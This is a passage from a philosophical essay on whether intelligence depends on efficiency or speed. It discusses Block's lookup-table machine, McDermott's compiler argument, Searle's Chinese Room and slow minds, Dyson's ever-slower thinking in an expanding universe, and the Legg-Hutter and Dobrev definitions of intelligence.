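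The tree is smaller than the list because it stores only one reply to each remark, so only the interrogator's sentences multiply the number of cases. Block's guess is probably too low. A hundred sentences of twenty words come to about 12,000 characters, which at one bit each would give about 10³⁶⁰⁰ conversations. McDermott gives about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, although his figures multiply out to the number in the table. These differences matter little, because even the smallest figure for an hour-long conversation is far more than the known universe could hold.

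### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, uses the size of the table to defend Turing's test. He assumes one bit per character and a conversation that runs at 16.67 bits a second, and calculates that a table the size of the universe could pass a test of at most 36.6 seconds. A rough check gives nearly the same answer. The Planck length is the scale at which physicists expect ordinary ideas of distance to stop applying, and the observable universe contains about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths. A table with one entry in each of these volumes would cover about 615 characters of sensible English, or about 37 seconds at Shieber's rate.

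Even that limit is too generous, because no signal travels faster than light. If the right entry is a light-year away, the machine needs at least two years to send a request and receive the entry. In his blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), Shieber explains that accounting for communication time lowers the limit to a few seconds.

Shieber had earlier accepted that passing a test cannot logically prove intelligence, but argued that it can provide statistical proof. If a machine has memorized good replies to half of all possible questions and a judge picks twenty at random, the machine will answer all twenty questions well about once in a million attempts. Real judges are more predictable, so a table of replies to popular questions would do better, but a judge who asks unusual questions can soon find one that isn't in the table.

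The physical impossibility of a giant lookup table is a good answer to someone who worries that a fluent talker might be one. It doesn't affect Block's main claim, which requires only that the machine's description contain no contradiction. If intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly, then anything with that capacity must be intelligent, including things that the laws of physics forbid. Block adds that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, so the machine's tapes could fit inside a head there. Pruss (2024) also treats the table as possible, while granting that it would need more memory than the universe could hold.

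The physical limit also rules out complete tables but not every unintelligent machine that could pass as intelligent. Block suggests that a smaller machine could combine a few trees with tricks like Weizenbaum's and do as well as most people, since people misread questions, get bored and ramble. McDermott replies that nobody has shown how a short list of tricks could make the table much smaller while leaving it recognizably a table. The burden of proof is on whoever claims to have such a machine, but calculating the size of complete tables cannot show that none exists.

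### Growth with the length of the conversation

Aaronson instead uses the table to argue that some program could pass any realistic conversation test. He supposes that two people would never exchange more than 10²⁰ bits before one was satisfied that the other was conscious, so a table covering every such exchange would be finite. Anyone who believes that no computer could pass must therefore argue about resources, particularly whether the memory or time needed has to grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, as the table's size does.

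Some philosophers and computer scientists go further and use the same difference to decide which machines think. They were replying to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules. They hold that a giant table would understand nothing, but they treat a compact program with exactly the same replies differently, because to explain its small size we would have to suppose that it contained representations of concepts and some ability to learn and reason. Aaronson finds this view extremely interesting because it would make the line between polynomial and exponential growth a line between things with and without minds, but he is reluctant to endorse it.

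The philosopher Daniel Dennett put a similar proposal to Block in 1978. He suggested that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly by a method that avoids an exponential explosion of search. Block answered that this concedes his point, since it makes intelligence depend on how a machine arrives at its replies. He also objected that if a mind must avoid exponential growth altogether, people may not qualify, because our own thinking might use exponential methods that work only on small enough problems. But if postponing the explosion for long enough is sufficient, some version of the table might qualify too.

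The table sizes above weaken the second half of the dilemma. In our universe, a complete table runs out of room within a few sentences, while people can talk for hours. A definition that required a mind to postpone the combinatorial explosion for an hour would exclude the table and include us. But whether the table was intelligent would depend on how much memory the universe could hold. The same table, working in the same way, would become intelligent if it were moved to a region of infinitely divisible matter. That is a strange result if intelligence depends on how something works.

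Another problem with a rule about growth is that a single machine doesn't have a growth rate. A table for one-hour conversations has a fixed size, and so does a person's brain. Growth applies only to a family of machines built for longer and longer conversations, and Aaronson himself doubts whether it makes sense to extend a test based on human beings indefinitely. Block makes the related point that no person could pass a test lasting five hundred years.

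Block doesn't think modest growth guarantees a mind either. He imagines a computer that starts with the position and speed of every particle in your body and calculates how they will move, including those in your typing fingers. If it can do this for an hour, the same equipment can do it for a year, because it solves the same equations over and over. It doesn't need a search that grows explosively, yet he thinks it would only be calculating the paths of particles while you did philosophy. He calls this conclusion arguable and only sketches an argument for it. Many people would find it much easier to believe that this machine thinks than that the table does, because tracking every particle in your body includes tracking whatever does the thinking.

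### A rule book for addition

Conversation is an awkward test case because nobody can write down complete rules for it. The computer scientist Hector Levesque instead asks whether a rule book for adding long lists of numbers could give the right totals without containing a procedure for addition.

A book for adding twenty ten-digit numbers could print every possible list of them next to its total, but there are 10²⁰⁰ lists, more than the number of cubic Planck lengths in the observable universe. A short book could instead give the hundred sums of two single digits and instructions to work from right to left, carry when necessary, and add each number to a running total. This is the method taught in schools, so the short book contains addition.

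An intermediate book could print the sums of all pairs of three-digit numbers, a million entries in all, and its user would carry from each block of three digits to the next. It would take more memory than the short book but fewer steps. Any book small enough to exist has to reuse its entries for many different lists, which is possible only because addition works the same way everywhere in a number. A book that ignored this regularity would need a separate entry for every list.

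A small rule book must therefore exploit some structure in the problem. But a clerk who uses the short book may not understand addition, since carrying by rote takes no insight and the book itself includes a small lookup table. A compact program that talked well would also have to exploit some regularity in what people say, but perhaps not the one a thinking person uses. The particle calculator, for example, exploits the laws of physics and contains no rule about gardening or tomatoes.

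### Could the table be a compressed mind?

McDermott challenges the verdict on the lookup table itself. He begins with a working assumption common in cognitive science, that an ordinary program could model everything about a person's thinking except perhaps conscious experience. Suppose such a program models Aunt Bertha and stores her beliefs, such as that her husband's name is Herb. In each round of conversation, it reads a remark, works out a reply from the stored beliefs and then updates them.

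A compiler is a program that rewrites other programs, often to make them run faster. McDermott shows how a compiler with unlimited resources could turn the model into the table without changing any reply. It replaces the instruction to read a remark with a separate branch for every remark the interrogator might type. Within a branch, the remark and Bertha's beliefs are both fixed, so the compiler can work out the reply in advance and store it. It then does the same for the next round inside every branch, and continues until it has covered the whole hour of conversation. The stored replies then include every effect that the belief about Herb could have on the conversation, so the program no longer needs the belief and the compiler can delete it.

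Real compilers make small changes of this kind all the time. McDermott finds no plausible point at which the program stops being intelligent. He concludes that if the model has mental states, so does the table, which is only an "optimized" version of it.

Small steps can still turn one kind of thing into another. The short book for addition can become the complete one if someone works out and prints one more total at a time. No single total makes the difference, but once they are all printed, the book no longer needs the instructions for carrying.

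The compiler's work causes more trouble for the argument. To insert the right sentence into a branch, the compiler has to go through the reasoning the model would use to produce it. By the time the table is complete, it has done this for every possible conversation. If running the model amounts to thinking, it is hard to see why going through the same reasoning in the compiler does not, though McDermott calls the compiler's transformations perfectly mindless. All the thinking would then have happened before the interrogator typed anything.

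McDermott makes almost this argument about tables that people write. An actor who sat in another room and typed Aunt Bertha's replies would obviously be cheating. So would a group of actors who prepared a reply to every possible next remark and sent the one that fitted. They could work two rounds ahead, then three, and eventually cover the whole hour before it began. He finds no delay long enough to make a recording of the actors a contestant in its own right, so he rules out any table that actors have written. The same reasoning rules out a table made from a model of Aunt Bertha, if the model thinks.

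McDermott has a better argument about the tree. A computer that runs for a limited time passes through a finite number of states, and one that remembers the conversation so far will hardly ever return to the same state. A diagram of its possible states is therefore a tree like Block's, even if the computer is running an excellent model of a person. Labeling the current position in the tree would take only about 60,000 bits, or less than 8 kilobytes. The tree shows which reply follows each remark, but not whether the machine produces it by reasoning or by fetching a stored sentence. We therefore cannot call a machine mindless just because such a tree describes it. This supports Block as much as it counts against him, since his point was that we need to know how the machine works.

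### Waste, borrowed thought or missing structure

Block often writes as if the problem with the table is that its thoughts are someone else's. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compares the table to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly on both boards, but his play is no evidence that he is clever.

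Borrowing cannot fully explain why the table is unintelligent, because the table need not have an author. Pruss requires only that there be a fact about what a person would say at each point in a conversation, whether or not anyone knows it. Block accepts in a footnote that a table produced by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent as one written by programmers. To take a less fanciful case, if Shannon's perfect chess player finished its search and stored the best move for every position, it would become a lookup table containing nobody's skill. Someone who regards exhaustive search as intelligent could say that this table borrows from the search, but an accidental table has nothing to borrow from. Borrowing also doesn't rule out intelligence, since intelligent people borrow constantly. Block points out that our intelligence is our own even though our parents did so much to produce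 it, and he would say the same of a machine that engineers had given general methods of learning.

Waste also doesn't explain why people refuse to call the table intelligent. Suppose the model of Aunt Bertha kept 10¹⁵⁰⁰ copies of each belief and updated them all together. It would be as wasteful as the table, but it would reason as before, and few people would stop calling it intelligent. A phrase book with ten questions and ten answers wastes almost nothing, yet nobody thinks it is intelligent.

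Neither the phrase book nor the table has any structure that connects one answer with another. In the model, a single belief about Herb affects countless replies, so if someone changes the name to Frank, the model will use the new name wherever it is relevant. Making the same correction in the table means finding and rewriting an astronomical number of separate sentences, and a mistake in one of them has no effect on the others. The table uses the earlier conversation only to locate the next reply.

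This also explains why waste is such a reliable symptom. McDermott considers an interrogator who says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. An enormous branch of the tree follows from that remark, and an almost identical branch follows from every other name he might have given. A program could merge these branches by storing the name in one place, but McDermott forbids this shortcut because a machine that used enough such shortcuts would no longer be a table. Each shortcut saves memory by connecting answers, and a table has to be so large because its answers have hardly any connections.

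This explanation for denying that the machine is intelligent is incomplete. Block says his machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, which may involve general principles of learning and problem solving, but he wishes he could say more. He also doubts that all the unintelligent machines that could pass the test share any interesting kind of processing. Nobody in this dispute has said how much structure is enough, so the case shows that the table differs from a mind but doesn't establish a minimum efficiency for intelligence.

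The machine that tests every string of letters lacks some of the same structure as the table, since a failed string gives it no information about the next one. But it works out its answer after it receives the problem, using a test that may contain a good deal of structure, such as the rules of logic or the way loads act on a bridge. Someone who rejects the table for its missing structure therefore has a weaker case against exhaustive search, and a still weaker one against Levin's search once it is running a program, such as elimination, that exploits the structure of the problem.

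## Can a mind be too slow to count as a mind?

The exhaustive search and the giant table are enormously wasteful, but they also use poor methods, so people who deny that they are intelligent may be objecting to the method. To test slowness alone, we must keep the method the same. Suppose a program thinks as well as a clever person and fast enough to hold a conversation, and someone then runs it on a computer a million times slower. It goes through the same steps and gives the same answers, but a reply that took one second now takes eleven and a half days. An efficiency floor can't exclude the slow copy, so if the copy isn't intelligent, there must be a minimum speed for minds.

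### A very slow room

The dispute about speed grew out of Searle's Chinese Room, which he summarizes in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990). A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside hand in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules to match the symbols by shape, and hands back answers that nobody can tell from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, since a computer running the same program would have nothing that the man lacks.

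The man in Searle's Chinese room would be extremely slow because he follows rules by hand. *Fast Thinking* (Dennett, 1987) cites the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski's estimate that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the rule book required as many, and the man performed one a second, he would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of a Chinese speaker's thought. The philosopher Peter Suber suspects that much of the appeal of Searle's conclusion comes from this slowness.

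### Thinking fast enough to act

Dennett argues that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence. In his view, a creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time to fend for itself is not "practically intelligent", however complex it is. His example comes from *Flatland*, Edwin Abbott's story about intelligent beings in a two-dimensional world. A critic objected that such beings were impossible, because a brain needs a dense web of connections and wires can't cross in a flat world. Dennett answers that signals could take turns at the crossings, like cars at traffic lights. A flat brain could then be as richly connected as ours, but it would be slower, and he thinks that would matter a great deal.

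Dennett immediately qualifies the claim. If the important events in a universe unfolded a hundred times more slowly, an intelligent creature there could slow down a hundredfold and lose nothing. It would be helpless only if it came to our universe. He doesn't believe that a mind suddenly appears above some critical speed.

Dennett also imagines two machines that run the same program, one of them made of beer cans tied together with string and about a million times slower than the other. Both compute the same function, but only the fast one can guide a body through the real world. He says we may therefore call the fast one a mind and deny that the slow one is.

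Dennett makes speed part of the concept of a mind, but only indirectly. He thinks a suitably programmed computer has a mind if it is fast enough to work with the senses and limbs of a body, so speed is necessary for a mind because it is necessary for controlling a body. But we can agree that a slow machine couldn't control a body and still think that it has a mind. Dennett himself says that if computers turned out to be too slow, AI researchers could still claim to have discovered the essence of mentality. If they were right, speed would not be part of that essence. He also mentions a suggestion that some patients with Parkinson's disease are not demented but have brains that are terribly slowed down and otherwise normal. That suggestion makes sense only if a slow brain can still think.

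Dennett combined this view with a bet that only an organic brain could control behavior as quick and clever as that of the *Star Wars* robot C-3PO. He suggested that perhaps each neuron uses the molecules inside it to compute, and that no electronic simulation of those molecules could keep up with them. The right program might then exist but run too slowly to be useful, like software for intercepting missiles that takes a thousand times too long. He called this argument inconclusive at best. Chatbots have since shown that fluent conversation in real time does not require an organic brain, which counts against part of the bet but not against what he says about relative speed.

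The philosopher Clark Glymour argues in *Buy and Use Thinking Things Through* (Glymour, 1998) that understanding means running the right programs fast enough, because timing is part of behavior. Puckering your lips over the course of a year isn't a kiss, and a reply that takes a thousand years isn't conversation. The man in the Chinese room can't follow a computer's instructions quickly enough to behave like a Chinese speaker, so his failure to understand isn't evidence that a fast enough machine would fail too.

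Selmer Bringsjord and David Ferrucci objected that the man could follow instructions from a computer in the room. Glymour replied that the computer would then be running the program, and the man's ignorance of Chinese would not show that the computer lacked understanding. This answers the objection well, because Searle's example works only if the man does the computing himself, which he would do slowly.

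But Glymour's examples don't show that speed is part of understanding. A kiss is a movement, defined partly by how long it lasts, whereas someone who takes a month to answer a letter may have understood it perfectly. If the answer takes a thousand years, the exchange fails because the other person is dead, but whoever answered may still have understood the letter.

### The magnet in the dark room

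Searle denies that slowness weakens his example. As Patricia and Paul Churchland (1990) report in *Could a Machine Think?*, he insists that speed is strictly irrelevant and that a slow thinker should still be a real thinker. He needs this to be true because his room stands in for computers of every speed. He also told Dennett that the power to control behavior is irrelevant by itself. In a 1995 exchange in The New York Review of Books, he accused Dennett of assuming that anything that behaves as if it has mental states must have them. Searle therefore agrees with a believer in slow minds about speed, but they disagree about whether the program would understand anything even if it ran fast.

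The Churchlands answer Searle with a parody set soon after 1864, when the physicist James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A critic asks us to imagine a man in a dark room who pumps a magnet up and down. According to Maxwell, the moving magnet produces electromagnetic waves. The room stays pitch-black, so the critic concludes that such waves cannot be light.

The magnet is moving about 10¹⁵ times too slowly to produce visible light. If it moves up and down once a second, its waves are about 300,000 kilometers long, while waves of visible light are shorter than a thousandth of a millimeter. By coincidence, the man in Searle's room is also about 10¹⁵ times slower than a brain, on Sejnowski's estimate.

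The Churchlands agree with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, and expect thinking machines to need an architecture more like the brain's. They use the parody to show that our reaction to a strange, slow case is poor evidence about what a process can do. The psychologist Steven Pinker emphasizes speed more. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he says that Searle slowed mental computation until people no longer think of it as understanding, just as the man with the magnet slowed the waves until people no longer see them as light.

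The conclusion depends on what "light" means. The Churchlands have Maxwell say, correctly, that the room is full of light too feeble for anyone to see. By analogy, a slow program could have real understanding that we fail to recognize. But in everyday speech, light is something that lets us see. By that standard the room is dark, even though the waves in it differ from visible ones only in frequency and strength. Similarly, we might use "understanding" only for certain computations that run at roughly our own speed, in which case the only differences between a slow program and one that understands would be speed and what we call them.

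An example in the encyclopedia counts against restricting the word in this way. If we met extraterrestrials who processed information a thousand times faster than we do, we would not conclude that we had never understood our own languages. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued against Dennett in 1989 that extreme slowness does not violate any necessary condition for thinking or consciousness.

Searle rejects the comparison with light because waves have physical effects, whereas symbols, as symbols, only determine the program's next step. He adds that someone could interpret the same shuffling of symbols as moves in a chess game or predictions about the stock market, so the symbols have no meaning of their own. If this is right, no program understands anything just by running, and the argument gives no reason to treat slow programs differently from fast ones.

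### Turning down the speed

In *Mind and Baud Rate*, Suber (1989) uses "baud rate" to mean the speed at which the parts of a system exchange information. He asks what would happen to a mind if we could slow its brain by turning a knob. The mind might stop suddenly, fade gradually, or stay as sharp as ever. He also imagines replacing the signals between neurons with pennies that people carry from one pail to another, perhaps walking between pails that are light-years apart.

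A slow processor can run the same software as a fast one and do the same work, but speed makes a large difference to some other things. If cooling slows the air molecules in a balloon, for example, the balloon shrinks, because the air outside still presses on it as hard as before. The molecules' speed matters here only relative to that of the air outside. If the air outside cooled as well, the pressure on both sides would fall together, and apart from the pull of the rubber, the balloon would keep its size.

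Suber then considers whether a slow mind would notice that it was slow. Signals take time to pass between our neurons, yet we don't experience any gaps. The gaps may be too short to notice, like those between the frames of a film, in which case we might notice longer ones. Alternatively, we might be unable to notice gaps of any length, because our noticing consists of the exchanges between neurons. In that case, we would be like the characters in a slow film. It hardly makes sense to ask whether they can see the flicker that the audience sees.

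For a program, the second explanation is correct. A program could notice a gap only if the gap changed its state, but a program that slows uniformly passes through the same states as before. It can detect the change only by comparing itself with something that hasn't slowed, such as a clock. In a note from 2000, Suber adds that if the gaps are undetectable even in principle, turning down the knob would make a mind slower but no less sharp.

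If a program counts as a mind at any speed, he asks, does it still count at zero speed, when it is stored on a disk in a drawer? The case for slow minds doesn't extend to this one, because a program running at any speed above zero eventually takes every step, while a stored program takes none.

Removing the minimum speed might also seem to allow too many minds, since an anthill, a swamp and the postal service all exchange information slowly. Suber answers that a mind also needs a particular pattern of exchanges, and that such patterns are extremely rare among all the possible ones. Natural systems are therefore very unlikely to contain one by chance, whatever their speed.

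The relative speed of communication within a larger system might still matter. Suber recalls a casual remark by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter that neurons in different brains communicate through speech and behavior, but much more slowly than neurons in the same brain. Perhaps that difference in speed makes two people two minds. Slowing both people and their conversation equally would keep the ratio of the two speeds the same.

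### Slowing the world as well

A driver traveling at 20 meters a second sees a fallen tree 60 meters ahead. She has to brake within about a second and a half to stop in time, and she reacts in half a second. If we slow only her brain a hundredfold, she needs 50 seconds to react, and the car hits the tree after three seconds. If we also slow the car, the road and everything else around her a hundredfold, she has 150 seconds to brake. She brakes after 50 and stops where she would have stopped at normal speed. She would describe the incident in the same words, and nobody in her world could measure the change, because every clock has slowed too.

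Dennett doubted whether slowing the outside world made sense. A computer simulation avoids the difficulty. If a single program simulates both the driver and the road, running it on a slower computer slows both equally, and the simulated car still stops in the same place.

Someone who believes in an absolute minimum speed must therefore accept that the driver could stop having a mind if her whole world slowed down, even though she would go on saying and doing exactly the same things. Suber asks whether such a minimum would be another fundamental constant of nature. No one in this dispute has suggested a value for it.

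Glymour could say that a year-long kiss is still a kiss if the other person is equally slow. "Fast enough" would then mean fast enough for whomever or whatever one is dealing with. This works for kisses, but it would make understanding depend on one's surroundings. The bolder version of Dennett's view has the same problem. It implies that the driver has no mind when only her brain is slow, but gets it back when the road slows too, although nothing in her head has changed. Similarly, one definition we discussed earlier made the giant lookup table's intelligence depend on how much memory the universe could hold.

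Those who think speed is irrelevant have to explain why slowness is such a serious handicap. They can do so by counting the steps available before a deadline. Suppose a decision takes N steps, the thinker performs r steps a second, and the environment allows D seconds. The decision comes in time only if

N ≤ r × D

If the driver and her world both slow down a hundredfold, r is divided by 100 and D is multiplied by 100, so their product stays the same. Her speed matters only relative to the deadline. A more efficient method would also help, because it would reduce N.

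Different tasks leave room for very different amounts of slowing. These times are only illustrative:

| Task | Time a person needs | Time available | Greatest slowdown that still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking for the tree | half a second | 1.5 seconds | 3 times |
| Answering a question in conversation | 1 second | 10 seconds | 10 times |
| Answering a letter | 1 hour | 1 month | about 700 times |
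| Proving a theorem | 1 month | no limit | any |

A person slowed a hundredfold could no longer drive or chat, but could still write letters and prove theorems. We would probably call this person severely disabled but still say they had a mind. This suggests that particular tasks require speed but thinking itself does not, so a fair test of a slow mind would need deadlines suited to its time scale.

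Even proving the theorem has a time limit in practice, because the thinker and its records must last until the proof is finished. The man in the Chinese Room would die, and his paper would rot, long before he had reproduced one second of thought. A more durable machine could work more slowly and still finish.

### Adding time to the Church-Turing thesis

The Church-Turing thesis places no limit on how long a computation may take. Šekrst and Skansi (2021), in *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, argue that this makes the thesis a poor guide to minds, which solve problems in real time. They restate the thesis as the claim that a Turing machine can solve anything that is solvable. On their account, a lucky guess is not a solution because it gives no method for dealing with similar problems, and a giant lookup table computes the right answers without really solving anything. They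 then use complexity theory to describe how much time and memory a machine or a mind needs to solve a problem.

In Šekrst and Skansi's example, the organizers of a conference have 100 places for 400 philosophers and a list of pairs who don't get along. Trying every selection of 100 people is a good method under the original thesis. Šekrst and Skansi put the number of selections at about 3 × 10²⁷ and say that a computer checking 10¹⁸ a second would need more than 30 years. The correct number is about 2 × 10⁹⁶, which makes their point much stronger, because checking that many would take roughly 7 × 10⁷⁰ years.

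The restated thesis still sets no deadline, and complexity theory can't supply one because it counts steps, not seconds. The thesis can therefore exclude a wasteful method, but not an efficient method that carries out each step slowly. To exclude that too, it would need to specify how much time the environment allows.

Šekrst and Skansi accept that slow, inefficient computation does not automatically rule out consciousness. They think polynomial running time is necessary only for selected problems and never sufficient. They also expect people to attribute intelligence more readily to a quick answer from thousands of computers than to a brilliant answer that takes a long time. They are probably right about how people would react, but Pinker argued that such reactions are unreliable when a process is slow.

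### Thinking for ever on a finite supply of energy

Slowness can even be an advantage when there are no deadlines. The physicist Freeman Dyson argued in *Time Without End* (1979) that life in a universe that expands forever could have unlimited subjective time on a finite supply of energy, but only by thinking more and more slowly.

Dyson's argument depends on a scaling hypothesis. Suppose we copied a creature with all the energies in its physical processes reduced by the same factor, and cooled its surroundings by that factor too. Dyson assumes that the copy would be alive and have the same experiences, but that everything in it would happen more slowly by the same factor. At half the temperature, it would have half as many thoughts in an hour.

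Each thought would also take half as much energy, because the energy needed to discard a given amount of information is proportional to the temperature. Half as many thoughts at half the cost means a quarter of the power. Dyson starts with a person who gives off about 200 watts at 300 kelvins, which is a warm room temperature, and has one moment of consciousness per second. He estimates that each moment involves discarding about 10²³ bits of information. Under his hypothesis, cooling would have these effects:

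| Temperature | Length of one moment | Energy per moment | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 kelvins | 1 second | 200 joules | 200 watts |
| 3 kelvins | 100 seconds | 2 joules | 0.02 watts |
| 0.03 kelvins | nearly 3 hours | 0.02 joules | 2 millionths of a watt |

A simplified schedule shows how an endless life could use a finite amount of energy. Suppose the creature halves its temperature after every 86,400 moments, which is one day's worth at the original speed. Each subjective day then uses half as much energy as the one before. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... never exceeds 2, so the whole endless series uses no more energy than two ordinary days. That is about 35 million joules, roughly the energy in a liter of gasoline. Every day would seem equally long to the creature, but the eleventh would last 1,024 ordinary days and the thirty-first almost three million years.

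A real creature could not cool this quickly. It has to stay warmer than the radiation that fills space, which is now at about 2.7 kelvins and cools only as the universe expands. It also has to radiate away its waste heat, and Dyson calculated that the power it could radiate falls as the cube of its temperature, while the heat it produces falls only as the square. Below a certain temperature, it would produce heat faster than it could lose it.

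Dyson's solution is for the creature to hibernate, so that it stops thinking part of the time but keeps radiating heat. Halving its temperature reduces the heat it produces while awake to a quarter, and the heat it can radiate to an eighth, so it can balance the two by staying awake half the time. Each thought still uses half as much energy after each halving, and the total energy remains finite. But the same number of thoughts now takes four times as long, instead of twice.

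Dyson estimated that on this plan a society as complex as present-day humanity could survive forever on about as much energy as the Sun radiates in eight hours. Its members could also keep in touch by radio across an expanding universe. In an interview for Web of Stories, he explained that the messages would carry information ever more slowly, but that waiting is not a problem when you have infinite time.

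The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman disputed this in *Life, the Universe, and Nothing* (2000). A hibernating creature needs an alarm clock, and waking up uses energy. A finite supply can't power infinitely many awakenings unless the energy each one uses keeps falling towards zero. Quantum mechanics also seems to limit how far the creature can cool. A finite object can gain or lose energy only in certain amounts, so at a low enough temperature it no longer has enough heat to change its state, and its thinking would stop. This would give each such creature a minimum speed, but the minimum would depend on its size and construction. Dyson replied that the objection applies to digital life, but not necessarily to life that stores information in continuously varying quantities.

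In 1998, astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, which creates a more serious problem. Dyson's plan requires the temperature of space to fall towards zero. If the acceleration continues at a constant rate, there is a horizon beyond which no signal can ever reach us, and physicists expect that horizon to give off faint radiation at about 10⁻³⁰ kelvins. Space could never become colder than that, so each thought would require a minimum amount of energy. The expansion would also carry distant galaxies out of reach, so any creature would have a finite supply of energy and could have only a finite number of thoughts.

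The number could still be enormous. By Dyson's scaling, one human moment at 10⁻³⁰ kelvins would last about 10²⁵ years and use less than 10⁻³⁰ joules. Krauss and Starkman therefore concluded that the conscious lifetime of any civilization would be finite, though possibly astronomically long. Dyson's plan could avoid this limit only if the acceleration eventually died away and space kept cooling.

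## Should a definition of intelligence count the resources used?

A slowed person, a giant lookup table and an exhaustive search could all give the same answers as a quick and clever person. Whether they are equally intelligent depends on how intelligence is defined. A performance definition is based only on what something achieves, while an efficiency definition is based on what it achieves relative to the resources it uses. AI researchers have proposed both kinds.

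### A score without a clock

The most fully developed performance definition is a formula in *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007). The paper compares definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and finds a common idea, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To make this exact, it describes an agent and an environment that interact in repeated cycles. In each cycle, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads up, and wins a dollar whenever it is right. If the coins are fair, the agent does best by always guessing one. If they are biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and may change its guess.

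An agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

where the sum covers every environment μ in a set E. The symbol π stands for the agent, and Υ (upsilon) for its "universal intelligence". E contains every environment that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance, provided that the total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An agent that collects 0.9 in a 5-bit environment adds about 0.028 to its score, while the same success in a 20-bit environment adds less than a millionth.

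The weights favor simple explanations, as IQ tests do. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. Legg and Hutter give a more complicated formula that fits the same four numbers and makes the next one 58, but no examiner would accept that answer. The weights also favor versatile agents. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess is only one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude program that records which actions have brought rewards would score higher because it could learn simple patterns in many environments. AIXI, the ideal agent that no computer can run, has the highest possible score.

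Legg and Hutter's formula does not include computing time. It treats the agent, π, as a rule that links every possible history to an action, and this rule does not specify how long the agent takes to choose or how much memory it needs. The environment waits for each action, and rewards accumulate per cycle, not per second. A person slowed down by a factor of a million would choose the same actions after the same histories, and so would have the same score.

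The formula does count one resource, experience. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that earns a reward of 0.9 per cycle from the start with one that explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 per cycle, and then earns 1.0. After 100 cycles the first agent has 90 and the second has 36. The second catches up at cycle 640. Because the formula limits the total reward, rewards must eventually shrink, so an agent that learns from fewer observations usually scores higher. Legg and Hutter say one could call such an agent "data efficient". Their definition therefore partly measures how efficiently an agent uses data, though it ignores computation steps, memory and energy.

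A lookup table can also score highly. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, points out that nearly all of an agent's score comes from a finite number of environments. The total reward in each environment is limited, so nearly all of it arrives within a finite number of cycles. A table that stored a clever agent's action for every possible history up to that point would score almost as highly as the agent, and a larger table would come closer.

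### Are resource limits "superfluous, or wrong"?

In answer to Block's argument, Legg and Hutter write that they "simply do not care" whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly inefficient one, such as a gigantic table of ready-made answers. They care whether the agent can solve a huge range of problems. They likewise answer Searle that understanding is important only if it affects what an agent can do.

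Legg and Hutter call adding resource limits to a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits on computation are unavoidable, every real agent already works within them, and the definition need not mention them. If the limits are avoidable, someone might discover a vastly more powerful kind of computing, and it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Legg and Hutter add that we do not normally judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller.

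The first half of this dilemma doesn't fit their own formula. Real agents work within limits, but the formula allows an agent unlimited time between actions. AIXItl, the version of AIXI that a computer could run, may need more steps to choose one action than could have been carried out in the history of the universe, yet the formula fully counts actions it could never finish choosing. The rat is a better argument, but it shows only that saving resources doesn't make an agent more intelligent. It leaves open whether enough waste makes an agent unintelligent.

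Legg and Hutter do count time in their proposal for a practical test. No program can calculate K, so they suggest replacing it with a measure that includes how long the environment's program runs. They reason that we would not usually call a very short program simple if it took an enormous time to run. An opponent could similarly argue that an agent's method isn't clever if it takes an enormous time. Legg and Hutter prefer to treat efficiency as a separate quantity, the amount of intelligence per unit of computation, and call increasing it a key goal of AI.

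### Averaging over an endless life

Performance definitions have a further problem if they ignore how long success takes. *Comparison between the two definitions of AI* (Dobrev, 2013) considers a definition that counts a program as artificial intelligence if it does at least as well as a human in every world where no error is fatal. The definition judges a program by its average success over an endless life, so no finite period of training affects the result.

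On Dobrev's definition, almost any program does as well as a real human, because humans die and the definition averages success over an endless life. Success is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and a program that repeats the same move forever scores 0.5. Suppose that a person scores 0.9 for 80 years, then dies and scores 0.5 from then on. The person's average is 0.504 after 8,000 years, 0.50004 after 800,000 years, and exactly 0.5 over an endless life. Legg and Hutter avoid this result by adding up a limited total instead of averaging, so what an agent achieves in its first 80 years always counts.

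Dobrev's first solution is to compare programs with an imaginary human who never dies or gets tired or bored. His second is to shorten the program's life to 100 games of at most 1,000 moves each, and to require an average success above 0.7 over a finite set of test worlds. This excludes a robot that would need a thousand years to learn to sweep a floor. It still allows a program that needs an almost endless computation for each move, because it limits moves, not the computer's steps. It also allows what Dobrev calls a "cramming" program, which stores what to do in each test world, like a student who has memorized the answers to every possible exam question.

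He therefore suggests choosing the shortest and most efficient program that passes. Both conditions are necessary, because the endlessly computing program (exhaustive search) is short and the cramming program (the giant lookup table) is efficient. But a longer program can often save steps, so someone still has to decide how many extra bits a saved step is worth.

### Definitions that include the cost

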